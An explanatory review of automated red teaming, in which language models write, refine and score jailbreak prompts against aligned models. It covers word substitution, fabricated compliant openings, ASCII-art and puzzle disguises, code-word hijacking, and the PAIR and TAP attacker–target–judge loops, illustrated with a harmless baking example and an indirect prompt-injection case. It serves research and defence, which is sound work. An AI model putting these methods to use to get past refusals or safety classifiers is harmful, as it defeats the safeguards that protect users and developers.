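# Using language models to write adversarial prompts against aligned language models

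## What it means to attack one language model with another

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. The companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests. At first, people tried to get past those refusals by hand. They typed a prompt, read the reply, worked out what had gone wrong and typed another. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used other language models to write the prompts, revise them and score the replies. Much of the published work calls this automated red teaming. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses and fix them, but the automated method works equally well for people who don't intend to fix them.

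### Refusals, and ways past them

Late in its training, a language model learns to refuse some requests. Pre-training, on text collected largely from the internet, gives it its general abilities, including some its developer doesn't want it to have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two stages that can follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a separate model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its replies score well on those predictions. If people prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer, the model becomes more likely to refuse. The resulting model is aligned in the narrow sense relevant here. This training mostly changes which replies are likely, and the model tends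 to keep the ability to produce the unlikely ones, which an attacker can try to recover.

Suppose a developer has trained a kitchen assistant to refuse questions about baking. It will explain how to poach an egg or sharpen a knife, but it won't say how long a loaf of bread needs in the oven, although its training data contained the answer many times. This example is deliberately harmless. Real studies use requests about things like weapons or malware, but the mechanics are the same.

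A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets the assistant to give the oven time anyway. Prompt injection is a different attack with a different victim. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise a web page about soup, and the page's owner has hidden a line in it telling any model that reads it to recommend a certain brand of saucepan. The user has asked for nothing forbidden and gets an advertisement. NIST traces the weakness to the fact that language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. (NIST calls this kind "indirect" prompt injection, because it also uses the term for some attacks that the user types in directly.)

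Attacks also depend on how much of the target model the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect the reply. With black-box access, the attacker can only send messages and read the replies, like any customer. Some services offer an intermediate level of access by also returning the probabilities of the words they produce.

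### Four roles and one search

The model under attack is the target. Any other language model that takes part is an auxiliary model, and it can do one of three jobs. A helper model prepares pieces of a prompt, such as a list of words that could replace "bread". An attacker model writes whole prompts and usually revises them after seeing the target's replies. A judge model reads each reply and scores whether the attack succeeded, which for the kitchen assistant means whether the reply contains usable baking advice.

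The standard roles are attacker, target and judge. NIST defines automated red teaming by these three, and *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps them but allows several models to judge together as a jury. Helper models are less often treated as a separate role, though the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes rewriting, finding synonyms and rating candidate prompts among the tasks that attackers now give them. One model can fill two roles. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used the target as the judge in one of its set-ups.

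Nearly every method in this field is an attempt at the same search problem. Write $g$ for the seed request, the plain question that the target refuses. Write $T(p)$ for the target's reply to a prompt $p$, and $J$ for the judge's score. The attacker is looking for

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; J(g, T(p))$$

that is, the prompt whose reply the judge scores highest as an answer to the seed request. The judge needs $g$ as well as the reply because a target will happily answer some other question. A friendly paragraph about leek soup is a fluent, compliant reply, and it should score zero if the seed request was about bread.

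Two things make the search hard. The first is that $p$ can be any text at all, so nobody can try every candidate, and under black-box access nobody can compute which direction to move in either. All the attacker gets is a reply and a score. The second is that models usually pick their words partly at random, so $T(p)$ can be a refusal on Monday and a recipe on Tuesday; strictly, the quantity to maximise is the average score over many replies. There is usually a limit on the number of messages too, the query budget. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the budget into the problem and adds requirements of diversity and coverage, which the bare formula lacks. Whether those extra terms belong there depends on who is searching. Somebody who wants the oven time needs one prompt that works. The assistant's developer wants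 to know about all of them. (And both are at the mercy of $J$, since a hard enough search will also turn up prompts that merely fool the judge.)

### The first large experiment

The idea took its present form in February 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write questions for another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, wrote the questions, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. To judge the replies, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher to estimate the probability that a reply was offensive.

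They compared four ways of producing questions, each of the later ones building on the first.

In the zero-shot method, the team gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They sampled half a million distinct questions, and the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) counted as offensive.

The few-shot method put five of those earlier questions into the prompt as examples. The sampling favoured questions that had drawn offensive replies. A question was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked if the classifier gave its reply a 100% probability of being offensive as it was if the classifier gave 0%.

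For the supervised method, the team fine-tuned Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass over the data so that the model would not just memorise the questions.

The team trained that fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding each question according to how offensive the classifier rated the reply. Without a constraint, this training tends to make a model repeat one successful question, so the team added a penalty for straying from the starting model's way of writing and tried weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

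The table also gives results for questions from an existing dataset, written by paid human adversaries. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap with one another, so a higher number means less variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
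| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Down the six machine rows, the questions become harder for the target and less varied. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it works very well and training reinforced that approach. This is a fine result for an outside attacker, but a developer gets something closer to many reports of the same bug. The zero-shot method, at 3.7%, may be more useful to a developer because its failures are spread over many kinds of question. When Perez and colleagues grouped those failures by topic, they could see specific habits, such as the chatbot's tendency to accept a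 dubious premise.

The large attacker's questions had become less varied as its success rate rose, but this does not always happen. The team repeated the zero-shot and few-shot methods with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, one fortieth the size of the target. Favouring past successes more strongly raised the rate of offensive replies from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU stayed at about 33. The questions became less subtle instead, and the share that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. The experiment was also an early hint that an attacker much weaker than its target can still be useful.

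To search for phone numbers instead of offensive replies, the team replaced the classifier that judged the replies with a simple pattern-matcher and steered the questions towards phone numbers. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained one, and some of the numbers belonged to real people. The team also let the attacker carry on whole conversations, writing each message after seeing the chatbot's previous replies. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on.

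This was not quite jailbreaking, because the chatbot's polite behavior came from a hand-written prompt rather than RLHF, and there was no seed request for it to refuse. In the notation above, $g$ is missing, since any offensive reply to any question counted as a success. Later work added the seed request and attacked targets with real refusal training, but it used the same arrangement of attacker, target and judge.

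### What the human version cost

The obvious alternative was to pay people to write the attacks, as Anthropic did the same year. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly, which produced 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and the team used these choices to train the preference model for its RLHF. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while the other kinds tested showed no such trend.

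Most workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, wages for the whole collection come to between $58,000 and $74,000, which is not much for a company that trains large models. But each new model needs a new round of attacks, with new recruiting and new warnings about upsetting material, and Ganguli and colleagues called the approach expensive and possibly slow. About 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks. Some of them, paid by the task, repeatedly submitted the same fill-in-the-blank insult question with different words in the gaps. The "invisible" problem therefore occurs in humans too, because people, like models, will find a formula if they are rewarded only for volume or hits.

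Both studies are too old for their percentages to describe current models. The gap in effort between people and machines has, if anything, widened. In November 2026 Anthropic presented Anvil. Skye and Eam (2026) describe it in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* as a system that uses Anthropic's model Claude to search for jailbreaks in the company's own models. Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of reasoning information, while human experts needed about 102,200, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026).

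### Why use a model, and who does

A language model suits this work partly because it writes ordinary prose. Searches that use a target's weights often produce gibberish. Gibberish prompts can work, but they are weak evidence of what a normal user might run into, and a filter for improbable text has a decent chance of catching them. A question from another language model reads like a question from a person. The tester can also steer that model towards a chosen subject with plain instructions, which Perez and colleagues said typically took a few minutes of trial and error.

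The attacker also does not need the target's weights. NIST notes that query access to each of the models is enough, so anyone with an account can attack a commercial system. The attack is easy to repeat as well. Sampling half a million questions from a 280-billion-parameter model was costly in 2022, but sampling another half million would have required no new ideas from people.

Developers use the method on their own models before and after release. Many academic researchers use it to compare attacks and defences. The review *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) searched six leading publication venues in mid-2025 for red-teaming frameworks, taxonomies and guidelines and, after screening, included 76 papers that red-team text-based models or agents.

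People with harmful aims are the third group, and there is less public evidence about them. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* how suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations, and report that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. This shows motive and some skill, but not that any of them used one model to jailbreak another, although Chen and colleagues point out that automation makes it easier for anyone who wants to try.

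Perez and colleagues warned in 2022 that adversaries could use their method against commercial models. They wrote that an outsider needs only one attack to succeed, while the defender has to guard against all of them. They also thought the defender has advantages, since a developer can search for attacks before releasing the model, with full access to its weights and training data and without the rate limits that slow outsiders.

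## Helper models that write parts of a prompt: keywords, substitute words and harmless-looking completions

Helper models do three main jobs. They list the words in a seed request that are most likely to trigger a refusal, suggest innocuous substitutes, and write harmless-looking text, such as the answer to an innocent question, which the attacker places before the request as context. An ordinary program then combines the pieces.

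Splitting up the work makes sense because most models capable of writing adversarial prompts now have refusal training of their own. Gopher, which wrote whole questions in the 2022 experiment, was a plain language model without such training. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) used an aligned open model, Qwen3.5-9B, for the whole job, and it often refused to write attack prompts at all. Of 48 training runs that each concentrated on one harmful behaviour, 40 never got rid of the refusals, and the resulting attackers had a single-try success rate of zero.

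### From a loaf to a shelf

In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a helper model to write the first sentence of a compliant reply to a request that the target would refuse. This sentence helps the attack because safety training tends to act mainly on the first few words of a reply. A kitchen assistant that seems to have already written "Here is how to bake a loaf" is less likely to refuse than one starting from nothing, since people seldom follow an agreeable opening with a refusal.

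Earlier researchers wrote these openings by hand, or got a jailbroken model to write a full harmful answer and kept the beginning. The second method is a bit circular, because an attacker with a jailbroken model hardly needs the opening. When Meng and colleagues asked an aligned model for the opening alone, it refused because the request was harmful, even when they told it that they didn't need a complete answer.

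Their solution is to have the helper answer a different question. Here it is for the kitchen assistant.

| Step | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the keywords | Helper | bake, loaf |
| Propose an alternative for each | Helper | bake → build, loaf → shelf |
| Swap them in the seed request | Program | "How do I bake a loaf?" becomes "How do I build a shelf?" |
| Answer the new question, keep the first sentence | Helper, then program | "Building shelves is easier than it looks, and anyone can build one." |
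| Swap the words back | Program | "Baking loaves is easier than it looks, and anyone can bake one." |

As before, $g$ is the seed request. $f$ is the mapping from keywords to alternatives, and $H$ is the helper. The helper answers $f(g)$, the program keeps the first sentence $b$ of the answer $H(f(g))$, and the opening is $f^{-1}(b)$. The mapping has to be one-to-one. If the request also contained "knead", and the helper had turned both verbs into "build", the program could not determine which one to restore.

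Applying $f^{-1}$ is awkward because the helper may use other forms of the words in the mapping. The mapping lists "build" and "shelf", but the helper wrote "building" and "shelves". A program that looks for exact words changes neither and produces "Building shelves is easier than it looks, and anyone can bake one", which doesn't work as an opening. A program that also looks inside longer words turns "building" into "bakeing" and still misses "shelves", which doesn't contain "shelf". Meng and colleagues therefore extend the mapping before they reverse it. They use a standard language-processing toolkit to add the other forms of each word, so that "building" goes back to "baking", "built" to "baked" and "shelves" to "loaves".

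Even the extended mapping restores only words. The second sentence of a good answer about shelves probably mentions screws, and swapping the nouns back would leave the screws in an answer about baking a loaf. Keeping only the first sentence mostly avoids this, since an answer tends to begin by restating the question. It also means that the opening contains no knowledge of baking, so the target has to supply it.

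The helper can itself be an aligned model because no single message contains a request for baking advice, and refusal training works on messages. The helper receives the baking question only at the start, when it is asked to find the objectionable words and suggest milder ones, a task much like content moderation. It then answers a question about carpentry, and ordinary code, which has no refusal training, puts the baking words back. Meng and colleagues point out that even the target can serve as its own helper.

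### Two attacks from one word list

Meng and colleagues built two attacks out of these parts. DIA-I fabricates an earlier conversation in which the target began its reply with the opening, then asks the target to continue. DIA-II gives the target the shelf question and the word list, and asks it to put the original words back before answering. The helper also prepares a worked example of this task, using a harmless request. The baking question never appears whole in the user's message, and by the time it appears in the reply, the target has already produced a fair amount of harmless text.

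The helper in the main experiments was Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The requests came from AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful instructions. Two versions of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, acted as judges. For five of the ten targets, the table gives the share of requests that LlamaGuard-2 judged successful with a single message.

| Target | DIA-I | DIA-II |
|---|---|---|
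| Llama-3-8B | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 52.8% |

Neither attack is better against every model. DIA-I works on more than half the requests against Llama-3-8B but on none against that model's successor, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Meta patched the weakness between the two releases. Measured success also depends on the judge. DIA-II's success rate against GPT-4o was 73.9% with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge, about 21 points higher than with another judge.

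With ten messages per request, success rose to 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o. After each failure, the helper rewrites the version with the substitute words by adding a reason for asking, changing the word order or shortening it, and the program then swaps the words back. The helper gets no information from the target's reply except that the attempt failed, so this loop is much cruder than those in which an attacker model reads each refusal and revises the prompt. Without the rewriting, success still rose with more messages, but more slowly, so some of the gain comes from asking again.

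The ablations, which removed one component at a time, don't show how much the helper's word-swapping adds, because no run replaced its tailored opening with a generic one that would fit any request. On Llama-3-8B, DIA-I fell from 57.1% to 1.0% without its replacement for the target's standing instructions, and to 14.4% without a step that criticises a fabricated bad answer and asks for a better one. On Gemma-2-9B, the same removals lowered it only from 90.6% to 86.9% and 79.8% respectively.

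### Choosing which words to hide

The data flow above depends on a good list of keywords. If the list misses "loaf", the request is still recognisably about bread, but if the list covers every noun and verb, the target model may not understand the request.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ArtPerception*, measured how much the choice of keywords affects an attack's success. Their helper, GPT-4o-mini, scores each significant word in the request from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is to trigger a safety filter. A program then draws the highest-scoring words, usually two, as ASCII art (large letters made of typed characters). On Llama-3-8B, 30% of 160 harmful requests succeeded with one message, compared with 16.25% when a simpler rule chose the words. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only those it gave the highest harmfulness score counted as successes.

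That is the cleanest measurement of a helper's contribution among these attacks. Hiding more words did not always help. Hiding two worked well on Llama-3 and Gemma-2, while hiding one seemed to work better on Mistral-7B. But the disguise added almost nothing on Mistral-7B, where direct injection, the simplest baseline in the comparison, succeeded 45% of the time and the better version of ArtPerception succeeded 45.6% of the time. With the settings that worked best on Llama-3, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests against GPT-4o, 25% against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 61% against DeepSeek-V3.

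In *WordGame* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the helper picks the one word whose removal would make the request look most innocent and replaces it with clues from which the target can guess it. For "loaf", the clues would mostly concern spelling, sound and usage, since a clue about flour and yeast would reintroduce the forbidden subject. The puzzles are deliberately easy because Zhang and colleagues argue that the prompt only has to look unlike the requests in the training data, and that extra difficulty mostly stops the target from understanding it. Other attacks had hidden words in ciphers or ASCII art on the theory that difficulty gets past the safety training.

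WordGame calls this query obfuscation and combines it with response obfuscation. The target has to reason through the clues before it reaches the request, so it would not naturally begin with a bare refusal or a bare answer. A stronger version, WordGame+, also surrounds the puzzle with unrelated quiz questions.

With up to 25 attempts per request, WordGame+ succeeded on 94% of AdvBench requests against Claude 3 and 90% against Llama 3, with GPT-4 as judge. These figures are out of date because the targets are from 2023 and 2024. The ablation, run on a random tenth of the dataset, is more useful today. Claude 3 refused every plain request. Hiding the word raised the success rate to 38%, making the target reason through the clues raised it to 46%, and adding the quiz questions raised it to 76%. With the same steps, GPT-4 went from 0% to 68%, then 80%, then 78%. Once a target already complies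 with many requests, adding more material to the prompt seems mainly to make its answers worse.

### Harmless text that comes first

A helper can also leave the seed request unchanged and write questions to ask before it. In an early example, *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used a helper to write preliminary questions that each look fairly innocent but gradually approach the seed request. The kitchen assistant might get a question about the history of village bakeries, then one about the morning routine of a baker in a novel, and then the question about the loaf. By that point, much of the conversation is the assistant's own text about bakers.

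The helper, an open model called WizardLM-70B, learned the pattern from three hand-written examples. With two preliminary questions per request and human judges, the attack succeeded on 86% of 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4, 52% against Llama-2-7B and 12% against Claude 2. Every target received the same questions. The helper refused to write questions for some extreme requests, and Cheng and colleagues counted those as failures. Because its questions have to lead toward the harmful goal, its task is much closer to writing an attack than answering a question about shelves is, and its refusal training makes it refuse more often.

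*Sugar-Coated Poison* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate helper model. A program looks up antonyms for the verbs in the seed request, and the target model uses them to write a request with the opposite meaning. For example, "How do I bake this dough?" might become "How do I keep this dough from baking?" The final prompt leads the target to answer the harmless version at length before it turns to the original.

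The attack succeeded 87% of the time on average across six target models, using all 520 AdvBench requests, up to three rounds of adjustment and GPT-4 as judge. The rate was 100% for DeepSeek-R1, 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Wu and colleagues also checked the judge on 300 replies. GPT-4's labels matched human labels on 90.3% of them, but it marked 10% of the harmless replies as harmful. That error rate is especially worrying for an attack designed to produce a lot of harmless text.

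In *Response Attack* (2025), the helper writes a mildly harmful reply, which the attacker inserts into the conversation as if the target had given it, followed by a short request for more. The attack's success rates across eight models were over 10% higher than those of nine other methods. But because the helper has to write harmful text, the method loses much of the benefit of giving it only a small, harmless task.

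### Too few phrasings?

One explanation for all this is that safety training covers too small a part of the language. Zhang and colleagues base their version on the pairs of replies used in preference training. Write $x$ for a request, $y_w$ for the preferred reply (the refusal) and $y_l$ for the rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model $\pi$ to reduce the average over all the pairs of

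$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $\pi_0$. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. But each term concerns one particular request and two particular replies. If a request looks unlike any $x$ in the data, and the natural reply to it begins with the solution to a puzzle, the loss does not directly train the model's reply, which then depends on how well the training generalises.

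The WordGame ablation fits this account, as does a small additional experiment in which Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated harmless task to each of two older attacks that Claude 3 almost always resisted. The success rate rose from 6% to 68% for one attack and from 0% to 46% for the other.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence because it trained a model on some disguises and tested it on others. The disguises were prompts that break off partway and invite the model to finish them. Safety tuning on three kinds of unfinished prompt did not protect the model against other kinds, most of which became more effective. The model had apparently learned to recognise surface patterns, as the coverage explanation predicts.

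*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) bases a training method on the same diagnosis. It describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which rewording a request without changing its intent makes the model stop refusing. The method trains a model to answer the disguised request as it would answer the plain one. The training set has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a jailbroken version, and the test uses 100 new requests in the same format. A good result on that test would show that the training works on new subjects, but not that it works on new kinds of disguise.

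The coverage explanation is probably right, but it is hard to refute because any jailbreak that works is, almost by definition, something the training failed to cover. It also doesn't explain what happens inside the model when it fails to refuse.

### Does the earlier text prime the reply?

The second explanation concerns what the target has just read or written. Meng and colleagues tested it on two Llama models. They measured the probability each model gave to a compliant opening straight after the harmful request, and again with about 100 words of harmless text in between. The harmless text made the opening more probable, even though the text and the opening didn't fit together. Meng and colleagues conclude that refusal training has less effect as an answer gets further from its question, and DIA-II relies on this.

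The test doesn't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the subject, though, because the harmless paragraphs were about the request's keywords. Putting an unrelated paragraph before the opening, such as one about leeks before an opening about bread, would have separated them. The measurement also covers only the opening sentence, and a model can begin agreeably and still give a useless answer.

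Cheng and colleagues compared relevant with irrelevant preliminary questions in a very small test of 15 requests to Llama-2-13B, each run twice. Two random questions gave a success rate of 6.7%, or 13.3% if the request was also rephrased. Two relevant ones gave 87.6%. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 87.6%; 26 would be 86.7%.) The rate was 20% with no preliminary questions, 73.3% with one and 90% with three. When they sent two questions and the request in a single message, the rate dropped to 40%.

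This seems to contradict WordGame+, where irrelevant quiz questions made a large difference to Claude 3. A difference in set-up may explain it. After the random questions, the seed request still arrived undisguised or lightly rephrased, and the target could refuse it at once. In WordGame+, the revealing word was missing, and the target had to work through the quiz within the same reply. So irrelevant text may help an attack when it changes how the reply has to begin, but do very little when it is just earlier conversation. This is a guess, because none of these studies ran both versions on the same target.

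In another test, Cheng and colleagues collected the preliminary questions and answers from Mixtral, a model with weaker safeguards, and pasted them in front of the request to Llama-2-13B. The attack succeeded 93.3% of the time. This was only two more successes out of 30 than when the target wrote the earlier text itself, too small a difference to suggest that borrowed text works better, but the target evidently doesn't need to have written it. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) draws a similar lesson from *Response Attack*, that alignment can hold up better against a harmful question than against unsafe material already in the conversation.

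Wu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the weights that set how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. As a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the weight on the second half of the prompt fell from 0.3 to almost nothing, while the weight on the first half settled at about 0.5. Attacks with longer harmless passages also succeeded more often. In their explanation, the dangerous part of the prompt gradually loses its influence on what the target writes.

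This explanation is not very convincing. The attention measurements come from the model's last layer and from a single, harmless request. Also, the harmful instruction is in the second half of the prompt, and the target eventually carries it out. If attention to that half has almost vanished, that would explain why the target misses the danger, but it is hard to see how the target still follows the instruction.

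### When "zebra" comes to mean "cake"

Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, examined the target model's internals. Their attack, Doublespeak, uses a helper model to write ordinary sentences containing a particular word. In the finished prompt, an innocent word replaces the forbidden one in both these sentences and the request. In a harmless demonstration, they gave ChatGPT sentences about slices of zebra and freshly baked zebra, then asked how to make a zebra, and it gave a cake recipe. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because zebra cake is a real striped cake and the recipe included the stripes. In a stranger version that replaced both the verb and the noun, Llama-3.1-8B correctly interpreted "sleep a truck" as "bake a cake".

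Yona and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes to see where in the model the substitute word's meaning changes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer every word has an internal representation, which is a long list of numbers. Patchscopes copies one of these representations into a separate prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and the model's output indicates what the representation meant. They tested all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 29 harmful requests and found that the substitute kept its ordinary meaning in the early layers but had taken on the harmful meaning in the later ones.

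Earlier research had found that a single pattern of activity controls much of a model's refusal behaviour. In this model, changing that pattern is most effective at layer 12, where the substitute word still has its harmless meaning. Yona and colleagues therefore suggest that the model checks for danger too early. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, where a program approves something that then changes before the program uses it. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, the word may carry both meanings at once, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but too little to trigger a refusal.

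These measurements reveal more than success rates do about what happens inside the target, but they don't establish why the attack works. They cover only requests where the attack had worked, 29 in all. A target that decodes a code word and still refuses must also represent the hidden meaning in some layer, and if it does so in the same late layers, the timing can't explain why the attack works. A second, simpler technique showed the change of meaning in one sentence on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but not on an 8-billion-parameter one.

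*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) summarises experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Some attacks weaken the refusal signals but leave the representation of harm in place. In those cases the model represents the request as harmful and still complies, so an early check that misses the hidden meaning can't explain every successful attack, and different disguises may well succeed for different reasons.

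As an attack, Doublespeak is uneven. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a single sentence of context raised its score to about 75%, against 28% for the plain request. Against closed models it managed 31% on GPT-4o, 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on o1. (These are average scores for how specific and convincing the replies were, with refusals counted as zero. They are not the share of requests that succeeded.)

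### Where substitution goes wrong

Sometimes the target reads the substitute word literally. In one Doublespeak test, "potato" stood for a weapon, and a Llama model produced a lesson plan on washing and storing potatoes. The smallest Gemma 3 models often missed the hidden meaning too. Adding example sentences makes the substitution easier to understand, but it also makes the larger models refuse more often. The attacker needs a target that understands the hidden request without recognising it as one to refuse, and that range can be narrow.

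ASCII art has a similar problem, because a keyword that the target model can't read gets past the filter but is no use in the attack. Llama-3-8B read 64.5% of random letter strings correctly in its best font and almost none in several others. Across eight settings on that model, Yang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often where the model read the letters more accurately, with a correlation of about 0.8 on their preferred measure.

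The target model can also respond to the ordinary meaning of a substitute word. An earlier attack called DrAttack replaced harmful words with the names of fruit, and Zhang and colleagues found that the replies were quite often fruit recipes. DrAttack then swapped the original words back into the replies. After this swap, a reply explaining how to make a banana smoothie appeared to explain how to make a weapon, and GPT-4 scored it as a successful jailbreak. The Dialogue Injection Attack avoids this error because it reverses the mapping only in the text it prepares, never in the target's final answer.

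Rewriting can also change a request's meaning more gradually. Meng and colleagues compared their rewritten requests with those of ReNeLLM, an older attack that paraphrases more aggressively. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, their rewrites averaged 0.82 on AdvBench and ReNeLLM's averaged 0.46. ReNeLLM's success rate fell when they counted only the rewrites that stayed close to the original request, because some of its successes had come from asking for something else.

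Finally, disguising the request may not disguise the answer. If the kitchen assistant ends up giving an oven temperature and a baking time, a classifier applied to its output has a fair chance of flagging the reply, however the question was worded. Meng and colleagues left such classifiers out of their defence tests, arguing that chat services send out each reply while the model is still writing it. But they used LlamaGuard to judge success, so an off-the-shelf classifier had flagged every reply they counted as a success. A live filter would have to work from the disguised conversation and might miss more.

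Some replies keep using the substitute word. A recipe that says "zebra" throughout gives a classifier fewer signs of harmful content, and Yona and colleagues report that Doublespeak got past LlamaGuard-3 92% of the time. Yang and colleagues had less success with ASCII art, which hides words only in the prompt. Adding LlamaGuard cut their success rate on Llama-3-8B from 30% to 14.4%.

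## The loop of attacker, target and judge

An attacker model can read the target's replies, unlike the helper in the Dialogue Injection Attack. If the kitchen assistant replies that it can't help with baking, the attacker can make the baking less obvious. If the assistant chats about bakeries but leaves out the oven time, the attacker can keep the same approach and press for the time. Much of the automated jailbreaking since 2023 uses some version of this loop. It is hard to tell how much reading the replies helps, because a program that sends thirty different prompts will sometimes succeed without reading any.

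### PAIR: revise and try again

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic version of the loop, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). Before the loop begins, the attacker is given standing instructions that state the seed request and include a few example prompts, with reasons why they might work.

1. The attacker writes a prompt, along with a short note on how it improves on the last one.
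2. The target replies to the prompt.
3. The judge scores the reply.
4. If the score counts as a success, the program stops and returns the prompt. Otherwise it adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a new prompt.

Write $A$ for the attacker and $h_k$ for its record after $k$ attempts. Each round is then

$$p_k \sim A(g, h_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = h_{k-1} + \big(p_k,\; T(p_k),\; J(g, T(p_k))\big)$$

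Only the attacker has this record of earlier attempts. Each prompt reaches the target as the start of a new conversation, so twenty refusals don't make the target more likely to refuse the twenty-first prompt.

In the main experiments the judge was LlamaGuard, which output only yes or no. The loop ended at the first yes, so every score the attacker received was a no, and all the useful information came from the target's reply.

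PAIR runs several copies of the loop in parallel, called streams. With $N$ streams of at most $K$ attempts each, the query budget is $N \times K$. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of at most 3 attempts, which allows 90 messages to the target for each seed request. Each message also needs one call to the attacker and one to the judge, so a failed run can make 270 model calls, although the usual figure includes only the 90 to the target.

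"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" uses many short streams of attempts because the first or second attempt was the most likely to succeed. Performance dropped when streams ran beyond 50 attempts, because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

### TAP: branch and prune

PAIR's attacker often produced the same idea in several streams, and many of its prompts no longer had the same goal as the seed request. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). Each round has four steps.

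1. The attacker writes $b$ variations of every surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model compares each variation with the seed request and deletes those that ask for something else. The target never sees them.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. The program keeps the $w$ highest-scoring prompts and deletes the rest.

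*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, a standard technique that carries the best $b$ candidates from one step to the next. PAIR is the special case with $b = 1$ and no pruning.

Mehrotra and colleagues set $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. The search can send the target 4 prompts in the first round, 16 in the second, and 40 in each later round, since at most ten prompts survive to have four variations each. The total is therefore at most $4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340$ prompts, though the paper uses the simpler bound $w \times b \times d = 400$. Against most targets, the search sent fewer than 30 prompts on average, because the topic check deleted many prompts and the search stopped at the first success.

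"Tree of Attacks" tests the method on GPT-4 Turbo with one part removed at a time. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even with 40 runs per request and any successful run counted as a success. Without the topic check, success fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. The drop in success is more surprising than the extra queries. The paper's explanation is that off-topic prompts can fill the ten surviving places and push out every on-topic one.

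### A short run on the kitchen assistant

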